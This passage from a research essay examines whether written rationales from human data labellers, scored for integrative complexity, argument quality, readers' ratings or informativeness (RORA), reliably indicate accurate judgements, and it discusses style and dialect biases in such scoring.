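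A larger experiment with newer models found a bias toward confident writing instead. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a language model rewrite 504 research papers in several styles while keeping the content the same. Six other models then reviewed the versions. Confident versions beat hedged ones 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as they lost. Native-sounding versions beat non-native ones only 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as they lost, and none of those differences was statistically clear. For 21% of papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one, while the reverse happened for 2.8%.

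The milder result for non-native writing may reflect better models or a gentler test, since the non-native versions were all grammatical and good enough to publish. The hedged versions differed more obviously from the originals, with about nine times as many hedges. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite research showing that native and non-native writers express certainty differently, so a penalty for hedging could still affect one group more than the other.

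The evidence on dialect comes from reward models, which score chatbots' answers and not raters' reasons. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 comparisons into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in North America. After translation, the scores from all 17 reward models they tested matched the original preferences less often, by 4 percentage points on average. In one example, a user asked for help with blood test results. A cautious answer scored higher in mainstream English, but an answer that offered to interpret the results scored higher in translation. The models also scored translated answers lower. But on tweets and other texts written by people, nine models gave the African American Language versions higher scores than mainstream equivalents and six gave them lower ones, so some of the penalty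 may be for clumsy translation.

The evidence on essay-scoring systems is also mixed. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, found that a standard system scored strong essays by second-language writers too low relative to native speakers' essays, with a gap of 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. But *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which tested systems for French, found no overall bias by language or gender, and only small language biases on essays that human graders also disagreed about. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on this kind of fairness in scoring by large language models.

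Having people score the rationales would not remove the problem. In the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament, Karvetski and colleagues found that readers' ratings of rationales correlated at .62 with a measure of length, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. People who write slowly in English, or who have little time, would receive lower scores because they write less.

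A modest bias in rationale scores can have a large effect when a developer uses a cutoff. Suppose two groups judge equally well and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's scores are half a standard deviation lower because of style. A cutoff that removes the bottom third of the first group removes 53% of the second. This matters for the EQM score because the evidence for using it on single judgements mostly supports penalising the worst rationales.

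Coyne notes that excluding groups from judgements of fact can be an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Excluding them can also make the labels worse, because people exposed to a harm may be the first to recognise it. If they write in a second language or a dialect, a style penalty would remove the raters a developer most needs.

### Measuring the bias and adjusting for it

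Defenders of weighting can reply that developers can detect and correct such biases. Developers could rewrite a sample of rationales in different styles, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with papers, and see whether the scores change. They could also compare groups of raters who do equally well on gold questions. If one group's rationales still score lower, developers could raise that group's scores to match.

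Fan and Yun trained their essay scorer to reduce the gap. They paired essays by native writers with essays by second-language writers that human graders had scored nearly the same, and taught the system to treat each pair as similar. The gap among strong essays fell from 0.103 to 0.062, and overall agreement with human graders improved.

However, about 60% of the gap remained. The method also relies on human graders to say which essays are equally good, so if they mark down second-language writers, the system learns to do the same. Gold questions avoid this problem, but only for labels with known answers. Developers would also have to know raters' language backgrounds. Raising a whole group's scores by the same amount would help its fluent writers as much as those who had lost marks for style.

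Another option is to have a language model rewrite every rationale in the same plain style before scoring it. The rewriting could remove useful information along with the style. If a rater writes that an answer "might" be dangerous, the hedge may reflect poor English or real doubt, and the model would have to keep or remove it without enough information to distinguish the two.

None of these corrections would justify giving some votes more weight than others. When a representative panel decides how much risk a chatbot may take, its members are entitled to an equal say, even if a perfectly fair score shows that some of them argue badly.

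## Whether complex reasoning marks an accurate judge

If a label can be right or wrong, weighting it by the rater's stated reasons requires some feature of those reasons that correlates with accuracy. One of the oldest candidates is integrative complexity, which psychologists have scored in politicians' letters and speeches since the 1970s. It seems a natural choice because someone who sees two sides of a question and how they connect should be harder to mislead than someone who sees only one.

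*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) divides integrative complexity into differentiation and integration. Differentiation means noticing different aspects of a matter or taking different perspectives on it. Integration means connecting them, for instance by describing a trade-off. A writer can differentiate without integrating, but needs at least two aspects or perspectives to integrate.

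Trained coders give each passage a single score from 1 to 7. Baker-Brown and colleagues published the standard rules in 1992 as *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual*.

| Score | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: one dimension, one consistent evaluation | None |
| 3 | At least two distinct dimensions | None |
| 5 | Moderate to high | The writer states a connection, such as a trade-off or an interaction between causes |
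| 7 | High | A general principle explains the connections and may show where they stop holding |

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that hint at the next step without spelling it out.

### Three rationales for one label

Here are three invented rationales for calling the ibuprofen answer harmful.

- **Score 1:** "Ibuprofen is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The chatbot should never suggest it to them."
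- **Score 3:** "The answer gives the user quick, clear help with a headache. On the other hand, ibuprofen can strain the kidneys alongside some blood pressure tablets."
- **Score 5:** "Quick, clear advice helps the user, but ibuprofen can strain the kidneys alongside some blood pressure tablets. Each question the chatbot asks makes its advice safer but makes the user more likely to give up, so it should ask only which tablets they take."

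The first considers only danger and allows no exceptions. The second also considers convenience but doesn't relate it to danger. The third explains how safety and convenience trade off and uses that to decide what the chatbot should have done. To reach 7, the rater would need to give a broader principle, perhaps about how the severity of a possible harm determines how much a chatbot should ask, and say when that principle fails.

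The scores measure the structure of the reasoning, not whether it is true. If the third rater had written that ibuprofen damages the user's hearing, the rationale would still score 5.

Weighting by complexity would hardly separate raters A and B, because both would score low. *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, a set of worked answers for trainee coders, treats a list of reasons for one opinion as a single perspective, however long the list is. A gives two reasons for "safe" and B gives several for "harmful", so each would probably get a 1, or a 2 for a qualification such as "most people".

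Coders train for up to two weeks and qualify when they agree with an expert 85% of the time or their scores correlate with the expert's at .85. Even trained coders dispute some passages. The guidelines listed one practice paragraph, about medical advances in wartime, as a 3 for years, until participants at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence could justify a 4. Official scorers give a 3 to another passage that would otherwise be a clear 1, because its author calls a situation both "hopeless" and "highly explosive", which they count as two distinct opinions.

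### From wars to forecasts

Early researchers treated complexity as a lasting personality trait and measured it by having people complete short paragraphs. In 1976, Suedfeld and Rank began scoring historical documents with the same scale, which let researchers study anyone whose words had survived.

A year later, Suedfeld and Tetlock compared leaders' statements in five international crises. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) recounts that complexity fell as the crisis deepened in the two cases that ended in war, the outbreak of the First World War and the Korean War. Complexity held steady or rose in the three that ended without war, the Agadir incident of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis. These results link complexity to peace, not to accuracy. A leader who has already decided to fight may speak more simply for that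 reason alone.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared the accuracy of experts with different thinking styles, using forecasts collected from 284 experts over about two decades. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate conflict between them, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. The foxes' probabilities matched events better. However, Tetlock measured thinking style mainly with a questionnaire, so the result is better evidence of how experts described their own thinking than of what a coder could see in their writing.

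### Scoring by computer

Coding by hand is too slow for a tournament with tens of thousands of rationales. AutoIC, a program that psychologists released in 2014, automates the coding with a list of more than 3,500 root words and phrases. Every passage starts at 1, and the program adds points for each word or phrase according to how reliably it signals complexity. For example, "on the other hand" adds 2. Signs of differentiation can raise the score only to 3. Higher scores require signs of integration, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".

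The program follows the manual's logic but doesn't understand the text, so a rationale that gives only one view could score a 3 because it contains "on the other hand." The manual warns human coders that such phrases are only hints, neither necessary nor sufficient for a score.

AutoIC's scores correlated with those of human experts at an average of .82 for whole documents but .46 for single paragraphs, well below the .85 that human coders need to qualify. The lower figure is more relevant here because a rater's rationale is usually one short paragraph. Averaging many rationales by the same person should cancel some of the error.

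AutoIC also distinguishes dialectical complexity, which comes from considerations that conflict, from elaborative complexity, which comes from considerations that support the same conclusion. Karvetski and colleagues describe the first as having more "howevers" and the second as having more "moreovers". B's rationale is a small example of elaborative complexity, because the effect on blood pressure, the strain on the kidneys and the missing question all count against the answer.

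Karvetski and colleagues (2022) expected only dialectical complexity to predict accuracy. Earlier research had found that people who wrote more dialectically tended to be less confident and less extreme, while those who elaborated more tended to be more confident and more extreme. Political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident (the study cites Tetlock's book), so a habit that lowers confidence should usually help them.

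### Complexity and accuracy in two tournaments

Karvetski and colleagues first tested this on the 2019 tournament, whose crowd workers could read each other's rationales but didn't work in teams. They compared each forecast with a strong statistical consensus from the same day. They excluded rationales under ten words and forecasts made when the outcome was almost certain, which left 27,507 rationales averaging 73 words each.

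They averaged each person's scores and correlated the averages with accuracy. The correlation was .20 for dialectical complexity, .17 for overall integrative complexity and .11 for elaborative complexity. It was .18 for comparison classes and .12 for word count alone.

The last figure matters because all these scores rise with length, with correlations above .70. A partial correlation estimates what would be left among people who write equally long rationales. If $x$ is complexity, $y$ accuracy and $z$ length, it is

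$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If the correlation with length is taken as exactly .70, then after controlling for length, dialectical complexity has a correlation of .16 with accuracy and elaborative complexity only .04. Extra reasons for the same conclusion therefore seem to add little information about a forecaster's accuracy once length is known.

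The second test used the 2011–2015 tournament, with 69,263 first forecasts on 481 questions. The researchers counted people who took part in several years once for each year, giving 1,948 results. Dialectical and integrative complexity each correlated with accuracy at .28, and comparison classes at .32. Only these three measures clearly beat word count. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, choosing the more dialectical of two forecasters would find the more accurate one 59% of the time in this tournament and 56% in the 2019 one.

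Teams may explain some of the difference between tournaments. Team members in the older tournament were more accurate and wrote more dialectically, which would raise the correlation across the whole group even if complexity barely predicted accuracy among people working in the same conditions. The 2019 figure of .20 is therefore a better guide for raters who work alone.

### How the classifier finds comparison classes

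The method for detecting comparison classes was fairly crude. To train a program, Karvetski and colleagues took 100 questions from 2019 and picked two rationales for each, one with a comparison class and one without. Pairing them by question kept the program from treating topic words as clues. If most comparison classes had come from questions about the price of gold, for example, the program might have learned to look for the word "gold".

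They then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the words in those 200 rationales. It relied on words for time, such as "year" and "last", for data, such as "average" and "highest", and for comparison, such as "between" and "below". For each new rationale, it estimates the probability that the writer used a comparison class. One of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales without seeing its scores, and the grades and scores correlated at .52.

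The program can't measure how good the comparison is. A forecaster who predicts a missile launch from the average number of launches per year gets credit even if a new treaty has made that average useless. The correlation with accuracy suggests this happens too rarely to spoil the measure. In labelling, the comparison might be with how often a standard dose of ibuprofen harms people who take blood pressure tablets. Few raters would know that figure, and no such figure would help a rater compare two poems.

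### What training and teamwork did to the writing

The organisers of the 2011–2015 tournament assigned many forecasters at random to train or to work in teams, so Karvetski and colleagues could see how each affected the text of their rationales. They also looked at superforecasters, whom the organisers had selected for past accuracy, and at forecasters judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. The baseline is an untrained forecaster working alone. The last two columns compare rationales of the same length.

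| Condition | Accuracy, in standard deviations | Words | Dialectical complexity (1 to 7) | Comparison-class score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | +16 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | +9 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Superforecaster | +0.23 | +26 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Judged on following the guidelines | +0.04 | +21 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The conditions that improved accuracy most also raised dialectical complexity most, as the researchers had predicted. But the changes in complexity were tiny. Each extra word added about 0.006 points to the dialectical score, and teamwork had about the same effect as 13 extra words. The researchers also combined all their text measures to guess whether a trained forecaster had worked alone or in a team. Given one rationale of each kind, they could tell which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

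These results don't show that complex reasoning makes people more accurate. Team members see each other's evidence, which could improve their forecasts directly, and they may write "however" because a teammate has just disagreed. A rater who never sees others' views has less reason to write that way, even if their judgement is equally good.

The same figures suggest a practical problem with short rationales. An untrained forecaster working alone would get a dialectical score of about 1.5 for 30 words and 1.9 for 100. Most of the short justifications by NVIDIA's raters would therefore score near the bottom of the scale, where a single "but" could decide which rater scored higher. Early complexity tests had a similar problem, with most scores between 1 and 2. In 1992 Suedfeld and colleagues advised giving people up to ten minutes to write each passage, but few companies would pay raters to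 do that for every label.

### Complexity scored by a language model

In a 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues tested complexity again in the 2011–2015 data, using both AutoIC and a language model. For single forecasts, the older text measures, including the AutoIC scores, barely correlated with accuracy. The best of them, a count of negative words such as "not", correlated at .03. The AutoIC scores are therefore almost useless for weighting individual labels.

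The researchers fitted a formula to all the older measures together for forecasters over a season. The comparison-class score had the largest coefficient, .048, while the coefficient for dialectical complexity was .004. The formula dropped the integrative and elaborative scores. Much of the correlation found in 2022 therefore seems to overlap with other features of the text, including the use of comparison classes.

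GPT-4o should have been better than AutoIC at telling a real conflict between considerations from an incidental "however". For two of the sixty EQMs, it looked for *Dialectical Reasoning* and *Elaborative Reasoning*. The fitted formulas dropped the dialectical pattern for both single forecasts and forecasters, and kept the elaborative pattern only for single forecasts, with a coefficient of −.001. They also dropped *Scenario Reasoning* and *Second Level Reasoning*, which give higher scores for considering several futures and for thinking about how others will respond.

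This doesn't settle whether a language model could make good use of complexity. Karvetski and colleagues describe the two patterns as preliminary indicators rather than a version of the seven-point scale. The patterns give no separate credit for explaining how conflicting considerations fit together. A formula can also drop a pattern that predicts accuracy if other patterns carry the same information. *Simplification Bias*, the strongest negative sign for forecasters, may have been dropped for this reason.

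This fits the EQMs' general strength in identifying poor judges. Treating a complicated question as simple was a sign of poor accuracy, but among forecasters who avoided that, adding perspectives seems to have made little difference.

### Conflict, pressure and evasion

Suedfeld and Tetlock, who did much to develop the measure, don't regard complex thinking as better. In the 2003 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues call complexity "normatively neutral", unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct. Most of their examples are of people whose writing was complex or simple for reasons that had little to do with how well they judged.

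One reason people argue in complex ways is that their values conflict. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) studied the American debate over slavery before the Civil War and found that moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union argued more complexly than either abolitionists or supporters of slavery. In a dispute over logging in British Columbia, the provincial government and its scientists, who had to consider both jobs and forests, also argued more complexly than either the environmental activists or the timber companies.

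The complexity of people's reasoning can therefore reflect what they care about. In a laboratory study by Tetlock, moderate liberals gave their most complex answers when asked about paying higher taxes to help the poor, and moderate conservatives when asked about paying them for defence. Each group valued both its own money and the cause. Similarly, a rater who cares about users' freedom as well as their safety has a trade-off to describe, while one who cares only about safety doesn't. If the label concerns how much risk is acceptable, giving complex reasoning extra weight would favour the first rater's values.

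Complexity also depends on the audience. Students wrote in more complex ways when they expected to discuss their views with someone whose opinion they didn't know, or with an expert who might judge their answers. The same kind of pressure made people more likely to put off decisions, pass them to someone else and attend to irrelevant information. Politicians can use complex language to look reasonable without intending to compromise, and raters could imitate that language too. But the 2022 study by Karvetski and colleagues cites repeated findings that interventions which raise complexity also tend to reduce overconfidence, so pressure to consider other views may sometimes improve people's judgement as well as make their writing more complex.

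Sincere complexity is hard to tell from a performance. Researchers have compared leaders' public statements with their private documents, reasoning that people have less reason to perform in private. Two studies found the expected difference and three didn't. Leaders may also write their diaries for future readers.

Fatigue, time pressure and too much information also tend to lower complexity. Robert E. Lee's average score fell from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania as the war turned against him, then rose again after he decided to surrender. When people write repeatedly about similar topics, their scores correlate in the .80s to .90s, but across different topics the correlations fall to between the .40s and .70s. A rater's complexity on medical questions may therefore be a poor guide to their complexity on poems, and a low score late in a shift may just be due to tiredness. The measure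 also assumes that people are fluent in the language they are using.

Simple judgements are sometimes right as well. In the 1930s Churchill described Nazi Germany as a gangster state that understood only force, while Chamberlain tried to balance deterrence with reassurance. Chamberlain's approach was more complex, and Hitler outmanoeuvred him. But Suedfeld and colleagues chose this example knowing how events turned out, and many other simple predictions have failed. The case shows that complexity isn't necessary for good judgement, which is compatible with a correlation of .20.

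The slavery debate is more useful for deciding where complexity might deserve weight. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, the moderates accurately predicted that ending slavery could mean a bloody civil war or the break-up of the Union. The abolitionists demanded its end whatever the consequences, and most people now think they were right. The more complex thinkers therefore judged the consequences well, but the simpler argument about whether to accept them has lasted better. Suppose a developer asks raters separately whether ibuprofen interacts with the user's tablets and whether the risk is acceptable. The developer would have some reason to consider a rater's usual complexity on the first question, but none on the second.

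## Whether a good argument marks a correct judgement

Integrative complexity measures how a rationale is organised, so false or irrelevant reasons can earn a high score. A grade for argument quality also covers whether the reasons deserve belief and support the conclusion, which seems closer to what a developer needs. Computer scientists have been building programs to grade arguments since at least 2010, but they have mostly compared the programs' grades with people's opinions of the arguments, and people can rate an argument highly even when its conclusion is wrong.

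### Finding the argument in a rationale

A program has to find an argument before it can grade it. *AMELIA* (2025) describes argument mining as automatically identifying and structuring arguments in ordinary text. A program marks the passages that state claims and premises, then determines how they relate, such as which premises support which claims. Some schemes also mark rebuttals, which answer objections.

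Rater B gives three premises for calling the ibuprofen answer harmful: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it can strain the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot didn't ask which tablets the user takes. The conclusion appears only in the label. B also leaves out the premise that connects the other three to the conclusion, that a chatbot should ask about such tablets before recommending ibuprofen. B offers no rebuttal, but could have answered A's point that a day or two at a standard dose is low risk.

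The program in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) identified main conclusions with 92.5% accuracy and links between premises and conclusions with 80.6%. It was less reliable at marking the passages that make up an argument, since about 80% of those it marked were right and it found 73% of those it should have. It couldn't handle unstated conclusions, but this matters little for rationales, because the label supplies the conclusion. The test of links ignored counterarguments and unstated premises, and the premises matter more because a rater with room for two sentences leaves a lot out. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, lists implicit premises among the things a program has to identify.

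Some rationales contain no argument. In *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) report that justifications on Good Judgment Open rarely fit argument-mining schemes. They read 400 justifications, half submitted with correct predictions and half with wrong ones. They found no logical argument in 47.5% of the justifications for correct predictions and 62.5% of those for wrong ones. If half of all predictions were correct, a prediction would have a 58% chance of being correct when its justification contained an argument and a 43% chance when it did not. Generic arguments were about equally common in both groups, at 14.5% and 16%. All 400 came from days on which the researchers' own model got the question wrong, so the figures may not hold for easier questions.

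### Three standards for a good argument

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined earlier theories into a taxonomy with three main dimensions, each divided into parts.

| Dimension | When an argument has it | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
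| Effectiveness | It persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | It helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | Acceptability to the audience, contribution to a resolution, rebuttal of likely objections |

Cogency is the quality most plausibly related to truth. If a rater's premises are true and together give enough support, the label is probably right. But Wachsmuth and colleagues replaced formal logic's requirement that premises be true with a requirement that they be acceptable, meaning "rationally worthy of being believed", because truth is often unclear. A grader who knows no pharmacology could find a false claim about kidneys as acceptable as a true one.

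An argument's effectiveness has no direct connection with the truth of its conclusion, since people can be persuaded of false claims. Reasonableness may have some connection, because it includes answering likely objections. Someone who answers objections has at least thought of them, and forecasters who looked only for evidence on one side tended to be less accurate. But an audience can accept every step of a discussion and still reach a wrong conclusion.

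Graders also have trouble telling the three apart. Wachsmuth and colleagues had experts score arguments from debate websites, and the scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81. Cogency scores correlated more strongly with the sufficiency of the premises (.84) than with their acceptability (.64), the part of cogency nearest to truth. A developer may therefore learn more from a cogency score about how persuasive an argument is than about whether its premises are true.

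The same collection has arguments for and against each proposal. One writer supported a ban on plastic water bottles because they pollute the land and people need them only in emergencies. Another opposed it because a ban would hurt the economy and compostable bottles were coming onto the market. Both arguments received the top score for overall quality, so if the question has a right answer, one of these top-scoring arguments supports the wrong one.

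### How well graders agree

To label argument quality, researchers have graders either score each argument on a scale or choose the better of two. Choosing is easier and more consistent, according to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), because graders don't have to decide what a score of 2 means. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores, as it does when people compare chatbot answers.

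Wachsmuth and colleagues scored arguments on a scale. Seven of them first scored 20 comments, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was at most .22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the guidelines, three of them scored 320 arguments from 1 to 3. Even the pair who agreed best reached only .26 for emotional appeal and .51 for overall quality. At least two of the three gave the same score 87.5% to 98% of the time, depending on the dimension, but three people picking scores at random would produce a matching pair 78% of the time. Expertise may not help much, since *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) notes that crowd workers handle the task comparably well.

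Researchers can't study such disagreements with most published datasets. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets, of which only 24 include the individual annotators' labels. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, one of the larger ones, each of 13,952 pairs has a judgement from only one crowd worker, so the dataset has no agreement figures.

Ocampo and colleagues tested twelve open-weight language models on that dataset. For each pair, a model decided which argument was better on logic, rhetoric or dialectic, or called a tie. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, made the same choice as the crowd worker 53% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have matched the worker 47% of the time, and random guessing 36%. Ocampo and colleagues also derived scores from these choices, and the model's scores correlated at .47 with the workers'.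 They report a Cohen's kappa of .49 for the model, but random guessing got .29 on the same measure, where it should get about 0. Treating 36% as chance agreement gives the model a kappa of about .27.

These models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which may do better. It is hard to know how much better, because nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed with the first. The Llama model's agreement was nearly identical on all three dimensions, between 52.8% and 53.0%. Its judgements may have reflected general impressiveness each time, much as the human experts' judgements seem to have done.

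### Tips that persuade and tips that help

Researchers can use forecasting to test whether arguments that people like lead to accurate judgements. In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) used explanations that forecasters had written on one platform and marked as possibly useful to others. Forecasters on a second platform saw these as anonymous tips, rated them from 1 to 5, and could follow a link to revise their own forecasts.

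Each tip therefore had up to three scores. Its rating was what readers thought of it, and its influence was how often they revised their forecasts after reading it. Its benefit was how often those revisions made the forecasts more accurate rather than less. Influence, which is measured by what readers did, is close to what the taxonomy calls effectiveness.

Ratings correlated with influence at .45 across 8,498 tips. Among the 4,317 tips that led to at least one revision, benefit correlated at only .01 with ratings and .06 with influence. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the better-rated of two tips would be the more influential one 65% of the time, but the more beneficial one only about half the time.

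The .01 probably understates the connection, because many benefit scores depended on a single revision by one reader, which could have helped or not by chance. The tips' text did contain information about benefit. Schwartz and colleagues trained a model on the tips' words, parts of speech and topics, and tested its predictions of benefit on 500 tips with more than three revisions each. The table compares the model with length alone, measured as the square root of the word count.

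| Correlation with | Rating | Influence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | .59 | .24 | .02 |
| Words, parts of speech and topics | .76 | .37 | .21 |

A tip's length predicted how much readers liked it but not whether it helped them. The tips readers rated highly also differed in wording from those that helped, even after adjustment for length. Highly rated tips had more numbers, quotations, parentheses and mentions of news articles. Tips that improved forecasts had more adverbs, more negative words such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas".

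However, raters' weights should reflect the writer's accuracy, which isn't the same as how much a tip helps readers. A tip could help by linking to a new poll that its writer had misread, and an accurate writer's tip could fail to help readers who already knew everything in it.

### Readers' ratings and the writer's accuracy

In a 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues compared ratings of rationales from the last season of the 2011–2015 tournament with the forecasts' accuracy. Readers rated how well each rationale applied a checklist from the forecasters' training, which included advice on comparison classes and other perspectives. The researchers kept the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings and compared their average ratings with EQM scores, which a language model produces by checking for sixty reasoning patterns. They repeated the comparison on the newer forecasts that resolved in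 2025. The table gives the correlations with accuracy.

| Forecasts | Level | Readers' ratings | EQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 tournament | Single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| 2011–2015 tournament | Forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| 2025 experiment | Single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| 2025 experiment | Forecasters | .33 | .46 |

In the old tournament, the better-rated of two rationales would accompany the more accurate forecast 52% of the time, compared with 57% for the EQM score. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers, because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Ratings were far more useful when averaged over a forecaster's rationales. The gap between .40 and .50 comes from only 141 forecasters, so it could be chance.

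Individual readers often disagreed. Their ratings correlated with each other at an average of .33, and chance-corrected agreement was .24. But noise cannot explain the weak result for single forecasts, because each rationale had about 11 ratings. If $k$ ratings correlate with each other at $r$, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

or about .84 here. As a group, readers had a fairly stable idea of a good rationale, but it had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate.

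### What readers reward

Readers' preference for length explains much of this. Length correlated with ratings at .62, nearly as strongly as the best EQM, *Fact Based* (.64), but with the accuracy of these forecasts at only −.03. Readers hardly penalised *Extreme Confidence*, although it was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast when the other patterns and length were held fixed.

Across the EQMs and length, features that went with higher ratings from readers also tended to go with accuracy, with a correlation of .45. But readers weighted those features very differently from how they predicted accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues fitted one formula to predict ratings and another to predict accuracy from the same features, and the weights in the two formulas correlated at only .06.

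Longer rationales may sometimes deserve their higher ratings. Kotamraju and Blanco found that 78% of the justifications for wrong predictions were under 20 words, counting punctuation marks as words, compared with 65% for correct ones. Some justifications were as short as "Returning to initial forecast." Karvetski and colleagues had removed everything under ten words, so both results could be right if length matters only among the shortest rationales. People who wrote longer rationales were also somewhat more accurate over a season (r = .24). A preference for length would therefore distort label-level weights more than rater-level ones.

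Models that learn from human grades can pick up the same preference. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) trained models to grade arguments on fifteen dimensions from their text alone. The models did moderately well on most dimensions, but a length bias in the training data made it hard to tell how much they had learned about quality.

People can also be drawn to answers that sound right. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied which features predicted people's choices between AI-written answers, mainly to maths and logic questions. Although such questions have checkable answers, plausibility was among the best predictors, along with correctness and completeness. The researchers defined plausibility as whether a rationale seems believable, regardless of truth. Correct answers usually sound plausible too,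 so the result doesn't show that people preferred falsehoods.

### When readers did better

In the 2025 experiment, readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the EQM score did (.19 versus .16). With 42,809 rationales, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers still favoured longer rationales, with a correlation of .53 between length and rating.

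One possible reason is that they rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, rather than applying a checklist. This may have drawn their attention to evidence that could change a forecast. The EQM formula was also at a disadvantage because it came from the old tournament. Both explanations are guesses, because the two datasets differ in so many ways.

Readers' ratings also remained informative among good rationales. Moving up within the bottom third of scores raised a forecast's average rank by 7 percentage points for both measures. Within the middle third and within the top third, the gain was 3 points for ratings and about 1 for EQM scores. A developer who wanted to give excellent rationales more weight, and not just give terrible ones less, would therefore have more reason to use readers' ratings than EQM scores.

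Readers and the language model were partly picking up different things, since their scores correlated at only .26. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two measures' correlations with accuracy and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2\,r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}}.$$

For single forecasts in the 2025 experiment this gives .22, compared with .19 for ratings alone. For forecasters, adding ratings to the EQM score would raise the correlation only from .46 to .48, and in the old tournament ratings would add almost nothing for single forecasts. Several people have to read every rationale to produce these ratings, so the extra accuracy would take a lot of work.

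### New information or the label again

A rationale can be long, clear and confident while adding nothing to the label, as in "This answer is harmful because following it could harm the user." An automatic test of how well a rationale supports its label would score that sentence highly because it restates the label.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a test that discounts such giveaways. It starts from a simple measure of information, which is how much the rationale improves a model's prediction of the label:

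$$\text{gain} = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{question, rationale}) - \log p(\text{label}\mid\text{question})\big].$$

For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the largest possible average gain is $\log 2$, or 0.69. A rationale that consists of nothing but the label gets close to that. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues added three steps before measuring the gain:

1. They train a small model to guess the label from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow the reasoning, so it relies on giveaway words, which the researchers can then identify.
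2. A language model rewrites those words once for each possible label, while the correct label stays the same.
3. They train the scoring model on all the versions and penalise it for relying on words whose connection with the label changes from one version to another.

In the example, "harmful" might become "safe" in one version while the label remained "harmful", so the scoring model would learn to ignore the word. B's sentence about the kidneys would probably stay the same, because the label alone doesn't give a model enough information to write it.

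Jiang and colleagues tried this on true-or-false questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The table shows the average gain for four kinds of rationale, with and without the extra steps.

| Rationale | Example | Simple gain | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | Chuck Norris is a person, and people can ride horses | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts and the label | The same, followed by "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.119 |
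| Restatement | Chuck Norris could ride a horse | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Label only | The answer is True | 0.673 | 0.038 |

The simple measure ranks the facts last. RORA scores them well above the two empty rationales, and adding the label barely raises the score. The gain of 0.115 is modest, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. With a stronger scoring model, the gain rose to 0.381, enough to raise 50% to about 73%, while the empty rationales stayed below 0.03. Scores depend heavily on the scoring model, so developers should compare only scores from the same one.

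RORA measures whether a rationale is informative, not whether it is true, so an invented fact could score well if it made the label easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues also worked with labels they knew to be correct. With raters, the label itself is in doubt, so the score would show only how well each rationale supports the label its writer chose. A and B would probably both pass, even though their labels are opposite. RORA could still find rationales that merely repeat the label, and a developer could ask the raters who wrote them for a reason before deciding how much their labels should count.

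## Whether stated reasons show how a judgement was made

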